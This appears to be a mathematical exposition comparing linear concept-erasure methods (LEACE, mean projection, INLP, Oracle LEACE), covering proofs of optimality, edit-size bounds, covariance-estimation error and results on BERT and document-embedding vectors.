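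The formula always satisfies the constraint. The columns of WΣ_XZ lie in the space that Π projects onto, so ΠWΣ_XZ = WΣ_XZ, and PΣ_XZ = Σ_XZ − W⁺WΣ_XZ. This difference is zero if the columns of Σ_XZ lie in directions where the data vary. They always do, because a combination of coordinates that never varies cannot covary with anything, though *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) lists this condition as an assumption.

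The choice of whitening matrix does not affect P, because any other whitening matrix is W followed by a rotation or reflection, which unwhitening undoes.

### Why no smaller edit exists

*LEACE* contains two proofs of optimality. The more geometric one starts by splitting the problem into d smaller ones. Let pᵢ be the i-th row of P, written as a column, so that the i-th coordinate of the output is pᵢᵀX. Then

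E‖PX − X‖² = Σᵢ E(pᵢᵀX − Xᵢ)²,

and the constraint also applies to each row separately: Cov(pᵢᵀX, Z) = 0. No row affects any other. For each coordinate, the task is to approximate Xᵢ as closely as possible by a weighted sum of all the coordinates, using only sums that are uncorrelated with Z. That is a regression problem with a restriction on the weights.

Two such regressions solve the running example. X1 is uncorrelated with Z, so it can stay as it is. X2 is not, and the only weighted sums uncorrelated with Z are the multiples of X1, so the second output has to be cX1 for some c. Since X2 = X1 + Z,

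E(cX1 − X2)² = E((c−1)X1 − Z)² = (c−1)² + 1,

which is smallest at c = 1. Mean projection sets c = 0 and replaces X2 by its average. But X2 consists of a part equal to X1 and a part equal to Z, and only the second has to go. The first part is still available in the other coordinate, so LEACE can rebuild it there. The value c = 1 is just the slope of an ordinary regression of X2 on X1.

We can treat random variables as vectors, with covariance as the inner product. A variable's length is its standard deviation, the squared distance between two variables is the variance of their difference, and two variables are at right angles when they are uncorrelated. The weighted sums aᵀX form a vector space of this kind, and the ones uncorrelated with Z form a subspace. The closest member of a subspace to a given vector is that vector's orthogonal projection onto the subspace. Ravfogel and colleagues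 used the same nearest-point argument to justify orthogonal projections in INLP, but here, unlike in INLP, the constraint determines the subspace.

For a binary label, the projection takes two lines of algebra. Let w = Σ⁻¹δ, the probe vector. For any weights a,

Cov(aᵀX, wᵀX) = aᵀΣw = aᵀδ,

which is proportional to Cov(aᵀX, Z). A weighted sum is therefore uncorrelated with the label exactly when it is uncorrelated with wᵀX, the best linear prediction of the label. To project Xᵢ onto the permitted subspace, subtract its component along wᵀX:

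Xᵢ − wᵀX · Cov(Xᵢ, wᵀX)/Var(wᵀX) = Xᵢ − δᵢ wᵀX/(wᵀδ).

The right-hand side uses Cov(X, wᵀX) = Σw = δ and Var(wᵀX) = wᵀΣw = wᵀδ. In other words, LEACE regresses each coordinate on the best linear prediction of the label and keeps the residual. Stacking the coordinates gives

P = I − δwᵀ/(wᵀδ).

With more classes, there is one prediction for each column of Σ_XZ. The residuals from regressing on all of them give the general formula with Π.

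LEACE is an orthogonal projection of random variables but an oblique projection of vectors, because the two settings define orthogonality differently. The variables aᵀX and cᵀX are orthogonal when aᵀΣc = 0, while the weight vectors a and c are orthogonal when aᵀc = 0. Whitening makes Σ the identity, so the two conditions agree and an ordinary orthogonal projection gives the right answer. In the original coordinates the conditions differ again, and the projection's kernel and range are no longer perpendicular.

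### One solution for every quadratic norm

Squared Euclidean distance weights all directions equally, but a network may be far more sensitive to some directions than others. A quadratic norm allows for this by measuring a displacement v as vᵀMv, where the matrix M (symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues) sets the weight of each direction. Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE minimizes the edit for every such M simultaneously, even though changing M changes which point of a subspace is nearest.

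The reason lies in the regressions. Orthogonal projection is linear, so if r(X) contains the best permitted approximation to each coordinate, then aᵀr(X) is the best permitted approximation to aᵀX, for any weights a. LEACE therefore minimizes the mean squared change along every direction separately. In terms of the eigenvectors eᵢ of M and their eigenvalues mᵢ,

E‖r(X) − X‖²_M = Σᵢ mᵢ E(eᵢᵀ(r(X) − X))².

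Each term in this sum is as small as the constraint permits, and the weights mᵢ are nonnegative, so the sum is also as small as possible. If the eigenvalues are all positive, the solution is unique except for how P acts on directions in which the data don't vary, which the formula leaves unchanged.

Suppose the network's next operation after the edit multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix A. Setting M = AᵀA shows that, of all affine erasers, LEACE also causes the smallest mean squared change in that operation's output, even though its formula doesn't contain A. The argument is only approximate for the nonlinear operations further on. Belrose and colleagues point out that a quadratic norm can locally approximate other measures of change, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between probability distributions, but the approximation is good only for small edits.

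An edit that is small in every direction can still change the direction a task depends on. SPLINCE, the method of Holstege and colleagues, makes a larger edit to avoid this.

### The binary case: one vector to measure, another to move along

The formula P = I − δwᵀ/(wᵀδ) is the general rank-one projection I − u vᵀ/(vᵀu) with u = δ and v = w. Mean projection instead uses δ for both u and v, and INLP uses w for both. LEACE uses w to measure how strongly a point expresses the concept, then moves the point along δ by a proportional amount. In the running example, δ = (0, 2) and w = Σ⁻¹δ = (−2, 2), so wᵀδ = 4 and the formula gives P = [[1, 0], [1, 0]] without any whitening.

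| Projection | Matrix | Kernel | Range | Guards the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | I − δδᵀ/‖δ‖² | δ | Vectors at right angles to δ | Yes |
| One round of least-squares INLP | I − wwᵀ/‖w‖² | w | Vectors at right angles to w | Only if w is parallel to δ |
| LEACE | I − δwᵀ/(wᵀδ) | δ | Vectors at right angles to w | Yes |

LEACE's projection thus has the same kernel as mean projection and the same range as INLP's first round. In the running example, LEACE and INLP both move every point onto the line x2 = x1. After either edit, the original probe gives every example the same score, but only LEACE also prevents any probe trained afterwards from detecting the concept.

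Software often stores examples as rows, in which case the code has to multiply by Pᵀ on the right. Forgetting the transpose makes no difference with an orthogonal projection, because its matrix is symmetric. With LEACE's oblique projection, the same mistake swaps δ and w, and the label stays readable. In the running example, the wrong matrix sends (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, 0), which leaves the class means at 1 and −1 on the first axis.

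### Whitening does not change what LEACE removes

LEACE removes δ, the same direction that mean projection removes, even though it projects in whitened coordinates and w appears in its formula. In whitened coordinates the removed direction is Wδ, which unwhitening turns back into δ.

*Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that also covers data with directions of zero variance. If Px = 0, then x = δ(wᵀx)/(wᵀδ), so the kernel consists of the multiples of δ. Holstege and colleagues likewise describe LEACE and SAL as projections with the same kernel but different ranges.

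Mean projection and LEACE have the same kernel, so they merge the same points and differ only in where they put them. In the running example, the points (1, 2) and (1, 0) merge at (1, 0) under mean projection and at (1, 1) under LEACE. Each output can be computed from the other, so both contain the same information, linear and nonlinear. Mean projection only shifts a vector along δ, and such shifts don't change LEACE's output, so applying LEACE after mean projection gives the same result as applying LEACE to the original vector. Applying mean projection after LEACE likewise gives the same result as mean projection alone, up to a constant.

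The choice of range still matters when the edited vectors are fed to a network that is already trained. The network doesn't first convert them into another form, so (1, 0) and (1, 1) are different inputs to it.

The shared kernel also means that whitening can't compensate for a badly estimated δ. Aimoldin and colleagues studied how to remove the shift between two measuring devices, such as a clinical and a wearable EEG recorder, using pairs of simultaneous recordings. With finite data, mean projection, SAL (removing one direction) and LEACE all delete the same noisy estimate of the shift, so on new recordings they leave the same share of the squared separation between the devices, measured relative to the spread of the edited data. The paper gives an exact formula for that share, assuming equal noise in every direction. If there are 64 dimensions and the shift is as long as the standard deviation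 of the noise in one coordinate of a paired difference, reducing the expected share to a half takes 63 pairs, and reducing it to a quarter takes 190.

### When the oblique and orthogonal solutions coincide

An orthogonal projection has a symmetric matrix. As Belrose and colleagues note, I − W⁺ΠW is symmetric only if Π and W commute. This happens when eigenvectors of Σ span the column space of Σ_XZ. For a binary label, δ must be an eigenvector of Σ, so the class means must differ along one of the principal axes of the data. Then w = Σ⁻¹δ is a multiple of δ, and all three matrices in the table above are equal. INLP finishes in a single round under the same condition.

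The simplest case is data that are already white. Gaintseva and colleagues use it to connect LEACE with activation steering, which controls a generative model by changing its internal vectors as it runs. To suppress a concept, practitioners often use mean projection, subtracting each vector's component along the normalized difference between the class means. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that this is the optimal affine eraser if the vectors have mean zero and identity covariance. This condition is stricter than necessary, because δ only has to be an eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

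The mean must be zero because mean projection and SAL, in their original forms, lack the constant b. Without it, they also delete the overall mean's component along δ, so their edited vectors differ from LEACE's by a fixed shift even when the matrices agree.

Away from these cases, the two projections can differ greatly. In the earlier example of two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and δ = (10, 1), both erasers move points parallel to δ. Mean projection puts them on the line through (−1, 10), which is almost parallel to the second axis, along which the data hardly vary. LEACE puts them on the line through (10, −1), close to the first axis, which has nearly all the variance. The kernel and range of LEACE's projection are only about 11 degrees apart, compared with 90 degrees for an orthogonal projection.

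### Total and within-class covariance

The Σ in LEACE is the covariance of all the data, so it includes the spread caused by the difference between classes. Classical discriminant analysis, which also looks for a direction that separates two classes, uses the within-class covariance Σ_in, the average of the two classes' covariance matrices weighted by class size. One might reasonably suspect that the two covariances lead to different erasers.

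They don't. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, state the standard relation between them:

Σ = Σ_in + p(1−p)δδᵀ.

Let w_in = Σ_in⁻¹δ be the direction from discriminant analysis, and let D = δᵀΣ_in⁻¹δ, the squared distance between the class means in units of the within-class spread. Then

Σw_in = δ + p(1−p)δ(δᵀw_in) = (1 + p(1−p)D)δ.

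Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives w_in = (1 + p(1−p)D)w. Rescaling w doesn't change P = I − δwᵀ/(wᵀδ), so both covariances give the same binary LEACE map.

*Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations* (2026) builds its eraser from the within-class covariance Σ_in and explains the agreement with LEACE by comparing edit sizes. Any eraser has Pδ = 0, so it must close the whole gap δ between the class means. In the original coordinates, this adds p(1−p)‖δ‖² to the edit size for every P. Erasers therefore differ only in how much they move points relative to their class mean, which depends on the data only through Σ_in. The same reasoning works for any number of classes.

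The equivalence requires Σ_in to be invertible, and in the running example it isn't. Within each class X2 equals X1 plus a constant, so Σ_in = [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Substituting the pseudoinverse gives w_in along (1, 1) instead of (−1, 1), and the resulting projection, [[1, 0], [−1, 0]], has an edit size of 5. It still erases the label because its kernel contains δ, but it is far worse than mean projection. This can happen whenever some linear predictor separates the classes without error, which is normal when there are more dimensions than examples. The total covariance is safe to use with a pseudoinverse because δ always lies in its column space.

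Near-perfect separation is common in practice. Ying and colleagues computed the square root of D for datasets on truthfulness, gender and other topics, using activations from three language models, and it was always above 20. With balanced classes, this means a linear predictor explains at least 99% of the variance of the label. They computed D on the same examples they used to estimate the covariance, which probably inflates D, but an eraser is also fitted to a sample of this kind.

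### Smaller edits outside the affine family

LEACE makes the smallest edit of any affine map. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, has shown that an eraser with access to the true label of each example can do better. For a binary label coded 0 or 1, the best such eraser is

x + (p − Z)δ.

It shifts all the points in a class by the same amount so that the two class means coincide, which leaves the arrangement of points within each class unchanged. Its edit size is p(1−p)‖δ‖², the part that no affine eraser can avoid.

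In another post, EleutherAI derived the best eraser that uses only x but need not be affine. For a binary label Z, it replaces the label with f(x), the probability that Z = 1 given x, and subtracts δ(f(x) − p) · p(1−p)/Var(f(X)). LEACE uses the same formula with the best linear prediction of Z in place of f. All of these erasers move points along δ, but they differ in how accurately they estimate the label. If R² is the share of the label's variance that the estimate explains, the edit size is p(1−p)‖δ‖²/R². So for a given δ, a concept that is easier to predict takes a smaller edit to erase. In the running example the linear prediction is perfect, so LEACE's edit is as small as that of an eraser given the label.

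Using the true label makes the edit depend on Z, so the edit can leave new nonlinear traces of Z. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks trained from scratch on vectors edited this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original vectors. LEACE and the eraser based on f cannot add information about the label, because their outputs depend on x alone. However, f is difficult to estimate in hundreds of dimensions, and EleutherAI demonstrated the eraser based on it only on a toy problem where f has an exact formula.

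## How much unrelated variance each projection destroys

For a binary label, mean projection and LEACE each remove one dimension, but mean projection can change the data many times as much. For a rank-one projection I − u vᵀ/(vᵀu), the edit size is ‖u‖² · vᵀΣv/(vᵀu)². Substituting each method's u and v, with w = Σ⁻¹δ, gives:

| Projection | u | v | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | δ | δ | δᵀΣδ/‖δ‖² |
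| LEACE | δ | w | ‖δ‖²/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) |
| One round of least-squares INLP | w | w | δᵀΣ⁻¹δ/(δᵀΣ⁻²δ) |

Mean projection's edit is the variance of the data along δ, and INLP's is the variance along w. If θ is the angle between w and δ, dividing the last formula by LEACE's gives

INLP edit = cos²θ · LEACE edit.

LEACE and one round of INLP both project points onto the subspace orthogonal to w. INLP moves each point the shortest distance to that subspace, whereas LEACE moves it parallel to δ, which is 1/cos θ times as far. One round of INLP therefore never moves a point farther than LEACE does, but it leaves a mean difference of length ‖δ‖ sin θ for later rounds to remove.

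These formulas hold when the constant b keeps the overall mean in place. Without b, mean projection's edit grows by the squared length of the overall mean's component along δ.

For all three methods, the edit size also equals the drop in total variance, the sum of the variances of the coordinates. For an orthogonal projection this is Pythagoras' theorem. For LEACE it holds because the output is a regression residual, which is uncorrelated with the part subtracted, so the variances of the two add up to the original. Other oblique projections can move points a long way and still increase the variance. In the running example, the projection onto the line with slope 2 has an edit size of 2, the same as mean projection, but it raises the total variance from 3 to 5. (LEACE can still lengthen single vectors, even though it cannot increase the total variance of the data it was fitted to.)

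Mean projection removes more variance than LEACE but no more information, because the output of either method determines the output of the other. The extra loss of variance matters when something uses the edited vectors as they are, such as a trained network or a search engine that compares distances.

### The part that every eraser has to remove

Closing the gap δ between the class means requires a mean squared edit of at least p(1−p)‖δ‖². This holds even for an eraser that is nonlinear or uses the labels, because the average displacements of the two classes must differ by δ. The label-based eraser x + (p − Z)δ, which EleutherAI calls Oracle LEACE, reaches this minimum.

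Anything above the minimum is a loss of unrelated variance, the variance within the classes. Replacing Σ by Σ_in + p(1−p)δδᵀ, where Σ_in is the within-class covariance, separates the two parts:

mean projection: p(1−p)‖δ‖² + δᵀΣ_inδ/‖δ‖²

LEACE: p(1−p)‖δ‖² + ‖δ‖²/(δᵀΣ_in⁻¹δ)

The running example has a total variance of 3. The difference between the class means accounts for 1, and the other 2 is unrelated variance.

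| Method | Edit size | Class-mean variance removed | Unrelated variance lost | Label guarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| LEACE | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| INLP, one round | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| INLP, two rounds | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

INLP loses no unrelated variance in its first round, but it removes only half of the class-mean variance. The second round removes everything else.

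The data can be written as X1·(1, 1) + Z·(0, 1). Mean projection loses the unit of unrelated variance because the unrelated feature X1 lies along (1, 1), which overlaps with the label's direction, (0, 1). *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a paper on how networks suppress overlapping features, gives the general rule that orthogonally removing one of two directions leaves the other with a share 1 − ρ² of its squared length, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. Here ρ² = ½, so mean projection shortens (1, 1) to (1, 0) and halves the variance that X1 contributes.

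A general linear map can keep the second direction intact as long as the two directions are not parallel. *Hidden not Deleted* proves that any such map must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which grows without limit as the directions become parallel. In the running example, LEACE leaves (1, 1) unchanged and maps (1, 0) to (1, 1), stretching it by the minimum factor, √2.

### Why faint concepts are expensive to erase

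LEACE's edit grows as the label Z becomes harder to predict from X. The exact relation follows from the edit size given above and R², the share of Z's variance that a least-squares probe explains.

The probe's prediction is p(1−p)wᵀX plus a constant. Its variance is p²(1−p)²wᵀΣw, which equals p²(1−p)²δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, and the variance of a label coded 0 or 1 is p(1−p). Dividing one by the other gives

R² = p(1−p)δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

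Solving this for δᵀΣ⁻¹δ and substituting into LEACE's edit size gives

LEACE edit = p(1−p)‖δ‖²/R².

LEACE's edit is 1% larger than the minimum at R² = 0.99, twice the minimum at R² = 0.5, and a hundred times the minimum at R² = 0.01. In the language-model datasets of Ying and colleagues, R² was at least 0.99 on the data used for fitting, so LEACE would lose almost no unrelated variance by this measure.

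A projection deletes a whole direction, however short δ is, so erasing a faint concept changes the data much more than necessary. If δ shrinks while its direction and the within-class covariance stay the same, the minimum edit shrinks to zero, but LEACE's edit approaches 1/(eᵀΣ_in⁻¹e), where e is the unit vector along δ. Mean projection's edit approaches the within-class variance along e.

The extreme case is a one-dimensional representation. Let X be 0 or 1 and let the two classes be equally common, with X equal to 1 for 65% of class 1 and 35% of class 0. Then δ = 0.3, and the minimum edit is 0.0225. The variance of X is 0.25, so R² = 0.09, and LEACE's edit is 0.0225/0.09 = 0.25. This edit removes all the variance, because a linear map can remove a label from a one-dimensional representation only by sending every point to the same value.

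### Why the smallest edit can reveal the label

Oracle LEACE makes an edit of only 0.0225 in the same example, but the result shows why EleutherAI attached a warning to it. The eraser adds 0.15 to every point in class 0 and subtracts 0.15 from every point in class 1:

| Class | Original values | Edited values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.15 and 1.15 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | −0.15 and 0.85 |

Both class means are now 0.5, so X guards the label against linear classifiers. But the two classes no longer share any values. Before the edit, the best possible classifier was right 65% of the time. Now a nonlinear classifier can be right every time, because the edit gave the values in each class different decimal places.

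EleutherAI therefore advises against training deep networks on vectors edited by Oracle LEACE. It considers the method most useful for a model that is already trained and frozen, because such a model cannot learn to use the traces. Oracle LEACE still provides a useful lower bound on the edit size, but matching that bound does not make an eraser safer.

### How far apart mean projection and LEACE can be

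Both edit sizes are averages of the same numbers. Let λᵢ be the variances of the data along the principal axes, which are the eigenvalues of Σ, and let qᵢ be the share of δ's squared length that lies along axis i. The shares add up to 1, and

mean projection edit = Σᵢ qᵢλᵢ, LEACE edit = 1/(Σᵢ qᵢ/λᵢ).

The size of mean projection's edit is the weighted arithmetic mean of the variances, and the size of LEACE's is their weighted harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the small values. So LEACE can make a small edit whenever δ has a reasonable component along some axis where the data vary little, because the label can be measured precisely along that axis.

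The ratio of the two edits is (δᵀΣδ)(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)/‖δ‖⁴. It is at least 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to Σ^(1/2)δ and Σ^(−1/2)δ, whose inner product is ‖δ‖². It equals 1 only when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, and then the two projections are the same.

Kantorovich's inequality gives an upper limit. Let m and M be the smallest and largest eigenvalues, and let κ = M/m, the condition number of Σ. Every eigenvalue λ satisfies (λ − m)(M − λ) ≥ 0, which rearranges to λ + mM/λ ≤ m + M. Let A be the weighted average of the λᵢ and B the weighted average of the 1/λᵢ, so that the ratio is AB. Averaging the inequality gives A + mMB ≤ m + M. The arithmetic mean of A and mMB is at least their geometric mean, so 2√(mMAB) ≤ m + M, and squaring gives

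ratio ≤ (m + M)²/(4mM) = (κ + 1)²/(4κ).

For large κ, the limit on the ratio is about κ/4. The ratio reaches this limit when half of δ's squared length lies along the axis with the most variance and half along the axis with the least.

Two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and δ = (1, 1), are such a case. Mean projection has an edit size of 50.5, and LEACE has an edit size of 2/(0.01 + 1), or 1.98, so the ratio is 25.5. With balanced classes the class means account for 0.5 of each edit. Mean projection therefore loses 50 units of unrelated variance and LEACE loses 1.48. (One round of INLP has an edit size of 1.01 but leaves 70% of the length of δ.)

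After centring, mean projection sends (x1, x2) to ((x1 − x2)/2, (x2 − x1)/2). This halves the large first coordinate and moves the other half, with its sign reversed, into the small second coordinate, whose variance rises from 1 to about 25. LEACE sends (x1, x2) to about (0.99(x1 − x2), −0.01(x1 − x2)), which keeps almost all of the first coordinate and leaves very little in the second.

The ratio can stay well above 1 even when δ is nearly aligned with one axis. If 98% of δ's squared length lies along the first axis, so that δ is only 8 degrees from that axis, mean projection has an edit size of 98 and LEACE has one of about 34.

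### Covariance spectra in practice

The upper limit depends on κ, which is hard to determine for real activations because the smallest eigenvalue of a sample covariance matrix depends on the number of examples and on rounding. That eigenvalue is zero if there are no more examples than dimensions. *Compression Hacking* (2025) finds that language models' hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. It adds a multiple of the identity to the hidden states' covariance matrix to make it invertible, so κ depends partly on that multiple.

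The overall shape of the spectrum is more informative. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the eigenvalues of activations in a network's feed-forward layers as a power law, in which the k-th largest is proportional to k^(−α). *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a power law with α above 1 for token embeddings, from the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare. With 768 dimensions, such spectra would give the following ratios between mean projection's edit and LEACE's:

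| α | κ | Largest possible ratio | Ratio if δ lies equally along all axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 203 | 51 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 768 | 193 | 3.6 |
| 2 | about 590,000 | about 147,000 | 422 |

These ratios are calculated from idealized spectra, not measured. A high ratio can also occur when mean projection removes little variance. If δ has equally large components along all 768 axes, mean projection removes 1/768 of the total variance whatever the spectrum, so LEACE can only reduce a loss that is already small. Mean projection destroys a lot of unrelated variance when δ has a large component along the leading axes and the difference between the classes doesn't account for most of the variance there.

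Where δ lies relative to the principal axes varies a lot between models, even for the same concept. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) compared two models that turn documents into 384-dimensional vectors. The documents were summaries of US Supreme Court cases, and the label was which of two publishers had written each one. In E5-small, 98% of δ's squared length lay along the first principal axis, compared with only 5% in MiniLM. The position of δ affects how much erasure helps as well as how much unrelated variance it destroys. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) reports that LEACE improves document comparisons more when the concept lies along dominant directions.

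Results from Kiepura and colleagues also give a rough lower limit on κ. In their document collections, the leading 18 to 23 axes held about 30% to 42% of the variance. The average variance along those axes was at least seven times the average along the others, so κ must be at least 7. The true value is probably far higher, because averaging smooths out the largest and smallest variances.

Edits of real BERT vectors suggest a smaller gap between orthogonal and oblique projections than the worst case. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues plotted a gender classifier's accuracy against edit size on the biographies dataset. Only LEACE reached chance accuracy with a small edit, but R-LACE came close, and they describe the R-LACE solution as very close to the LEACE one. Mean projection is an exact one-dimensional solution of R-LACE, so the orthogonal and oblique edits were probably similar in size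 for gender in these vectors.

The gap was easier to see for grammatical labels. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, measured the average cosine similarity between BERT's original vectors and the edited ones, where 1 means that the direction of a vector did not change. These are their results with the target word masked:

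| Method | Grammatical relations (41 classes) | Fine part-of-speech tags (45) | Coarse part-of-speech tags (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Mean projection | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| LEACE | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Random directions, one per class | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

For an orthogonal projection, the squared cosine between a vector and its projection is the share of the vector's squared length that remains. Mean projection therefore removed about a third of the squared length for grammatical relations, although it removed only 41 of BERT's 768 dimensions, or about 5%. The class means differ along directions in which the vectors are unusually large.

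Part of LEACE's advantage in this table may come from preserving the overall mean rather than from its oblique angle. Cosine similarity measures vectors from the origin, so deleting part of that mean also lowers mean projection's score, and adding a constant b would restore the deleted part. The results for unmasked words are similar, except that LEACE appears slightly worse than mean projection on coarse tags (0.89 against 0.91). Two columns of LEACE's results may be swapped there, because removing 12 random directions also appears to do more damage than removing 45.

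### More than two classes

Removing fewer than k − 1 dimensions is sometimes enough to erase k classes. For example, if the mean vectors for bad, average and good reviews lie on a line, Σ_XZ has rank 1, and removing one dimension erases all three classes.

Let Q be the orthogonal projection onto the column space of Σ_XZ, and let Π be the orthogonal projection onto the column space of Σ^(−1/2)Σ_XZ. The edit size is tr(QΣ) for mean projection (or for SAL, if it removes every direction in the column space) and tr(ΠΣ) for LEACE, where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Each is the total variance of the data within a subspace, and the two subspaces have the same dimension. Oracle LEACE again reaches the minimum edit size for any eraser, which is the variance between the class means, Σⱼ pⱼ‖μⱼ − μ‖², where pⱼ is the share of class j, μⱼ is its mean and μ is the overall mean.

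Kiepura and colleagues found that every LEACE map they fitted to class labels removed exactly one fewer dimension than there were classes. INLP removes far more dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE reduced the rank of the vectors by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced it by 360, but a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

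The computed rank of a data matrix can be misleading, however. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that erasing 12 coarse tags by mean projection raised the rank of unmasked BERT vectors from 739 to 756, and had no clear explanation. But 756 is 768 − 12, and the ranks for their other two sets of labels were also exactly 768 minus the number of classes. Rounding errors had probably added a little noise to every dimension that the projection did not remove.

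### When the exact solution erases everything

LEACE also works for labels that are lists of continuous numbers, with squared error as the loss, but the limit of k − 1 dimensions doesn't apply to them. If Σ_XZ has rank d, its columns span the whole space, so the kernel condition PΣ_XZ = 0 holds only when P is zero.

In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (October 2026), Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues asked what a medical model learns from raw data, such as an X-ray video of the heart's arteries, beyond the features a clinician would use. One approach is to erase those features from the model's representation and see what predictive information remains.

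Their theoretical example has a representation with four independent coordinates, with variances 2, 1, 0.01 and 0.02. The clinician's features are four matching numbers. The first is an exact copy, the second has a correlation of 0.7 with its counterpart, and the last two are poor proxies with correlations of 0.3. The cross-covariance is

Σ_XZ = diag(2, 0.7, 0.003, 0.006).

This matrix is invertible, so exact LEACE sends every input to the same point. The entries 0.003 and 0.006 are enough to delete the last two coordinates completely, because the kernel condition applies equally to weak and strong covariances. Any other affine eraser, including the generalization of mean projection, would do the same.

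Tello Ayala and colleagues compare this with ordinary regression, which predicts the representation from the clinician's features and keeps the residual. Its formula is that of Oracle LEACE, X − Σ_XZΣ_ZZ⁺(Z − E[Z]), where Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of the features. Regression removes 2.49 of the total variance of 3.03, whereas LEACE removes all of it. From the residual, a linear predictor can still explain 51% of the variance of the original second coordinate and 91% of each of the last two. The residual is uncorrelated with the clinician's features, as guardedness requires, but computing it requires those features as well as X. Anyone who has both the residual and the features can reconstruct the original representation exactly.

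Their own method whitens the data as LEACE does but removes only the directions whose correlation with the clinician's features reaches a threshold. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 deletes the first two coordinates and keeps the last two intact. The method loses guardedness because the weak correlations remain, but it keeps information that the clinician's features barely contain.

Finite samples make the collapse more likely. Even if X and a list of d continuous measurements are unrelated, their sample covariances are almost never exactly zero, and the sample version of Σ_XZ will usually be invertible. An exact eraser fitted to that sample would delete the entire representation to remove correlations that arose by chance.

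## Covariance estimates, norm growth and projections between the two kinds

Mean projection needs only d numbers from the data, the coordinates of δ. LEACE also needs the covariance matrix Σ, which has 295,296 distinct entries when d = 768, and has to invert it. Storing the matrix is easy enough. The README of EleutherAI's concept-erasure library, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, describes a fitter that updates its statistics batch by batch and uses memory proportional to d². The finished eraser needs much less memory, proportional to d times the number of classes.

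Inverting the matrix is harder, because the smallest variances become the largest weights. Along a principal axis with variance λᵢ, the probe vector w has the component δᵢ/λᵢ. Estimating a variance of 0.0001 as 0.00005 doubles that component. When there are no more examples than dimensions, some estimated variances are exactly zero. *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation* (2009), a signal-processing paper, notes that standard covariance estimates perform poorly when there are many dimensions and few samples.

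### Errors in the covariance

A bad covariance estimate doesn't stop LEACE from erasing the label. For any v with vᵀδ ≠ 0,

(I − δvᵀ/(vᵀδ))δ = δ − δ = 0.

The projection removes whatever estimate of δ it receives, even if v is far from the true w. What suffers is the edit size, ‖δ‖² · vᵀΣv/(vᵀδ)². Let ρ be the correlation between vᵀX and wᵀX. Their covariance is vᵀΣw = vᵀδ, and wᵀX has variance δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, so

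edit size = LEACE edit/ρ².

A correlation of 0.9 makes the edit 23% larger than necessary. In the running example, mean projection measures points by X2, whose correlation with Z is 1/√2, so its edit is twice as large as LEACE's.

If the vectors in each class follow a normal distribution with a common covariance, estimating that covariance from n examples increases the unrelated variance that LEACE destroys on new data by a fraction that averages (d−1)/(n−d−2). We can derive this in coordinates where the within-class covariance is the identity and the estimated δ lies along the first axis. With the exact covariance, v would also lie along the first axis. The estimated v instead subtracts a regression of the first coordinate on the other d−1. The true regression coefficients are zero, but a finite sample gives nonzero ones, and the sum of their squares is the fractional increase in destroyed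 variance.

On the fitting data the error goes the other way, because the regression has adapted to that sample. For d = 768, these are the average losses of unrelated variance, relative to the loss with an exact covariance:

| Examples | Apparent loss on the fitting data | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.04 | 26.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| 1,536 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 7,680 | 0.90 | 1.1 |

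LEACE's edit looks smallest on the fitting data exactly when it is worst on new data. Mean projection does not have this problem. If an exact LEACE would lose half as much unrelated variance as mean projection, fitted LEACE needs about 2d examples to do better than mean projection on new data, where d is the dimension of the representation.

To compute the pseudoinverse W⁺, software has to choose a cutoff below which it treats a variance as zero. The general formula I − W⁺ΠW then leaves any part of δ in the directions below the cutoff untouched. This part may be tiny, but a classifier that rescales its inputs could still use it. For a binary label, writing the projection as I − δvᵀ/(vᵀδ) with the full δ removes all of δ.

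### Errors in the mean difference

An error in δ is more serious, because it leaves the label readable on new data. Suppose the estimate is δ + ξ, where ξ is the sampling error. The projection sends δ + ξ to zero, so the true mean difference becomes

Pδ = −Pξ.

The mean difference left after erasure depends on the sampling error, however strong the original signal was. He et al. reach the same conclusion for strong signals, where the squared length of the remaining difference scales with d/n in whitened coordinates. The error affects mean projection and LEACE equally, because both remove the same estimate of the mean difference.

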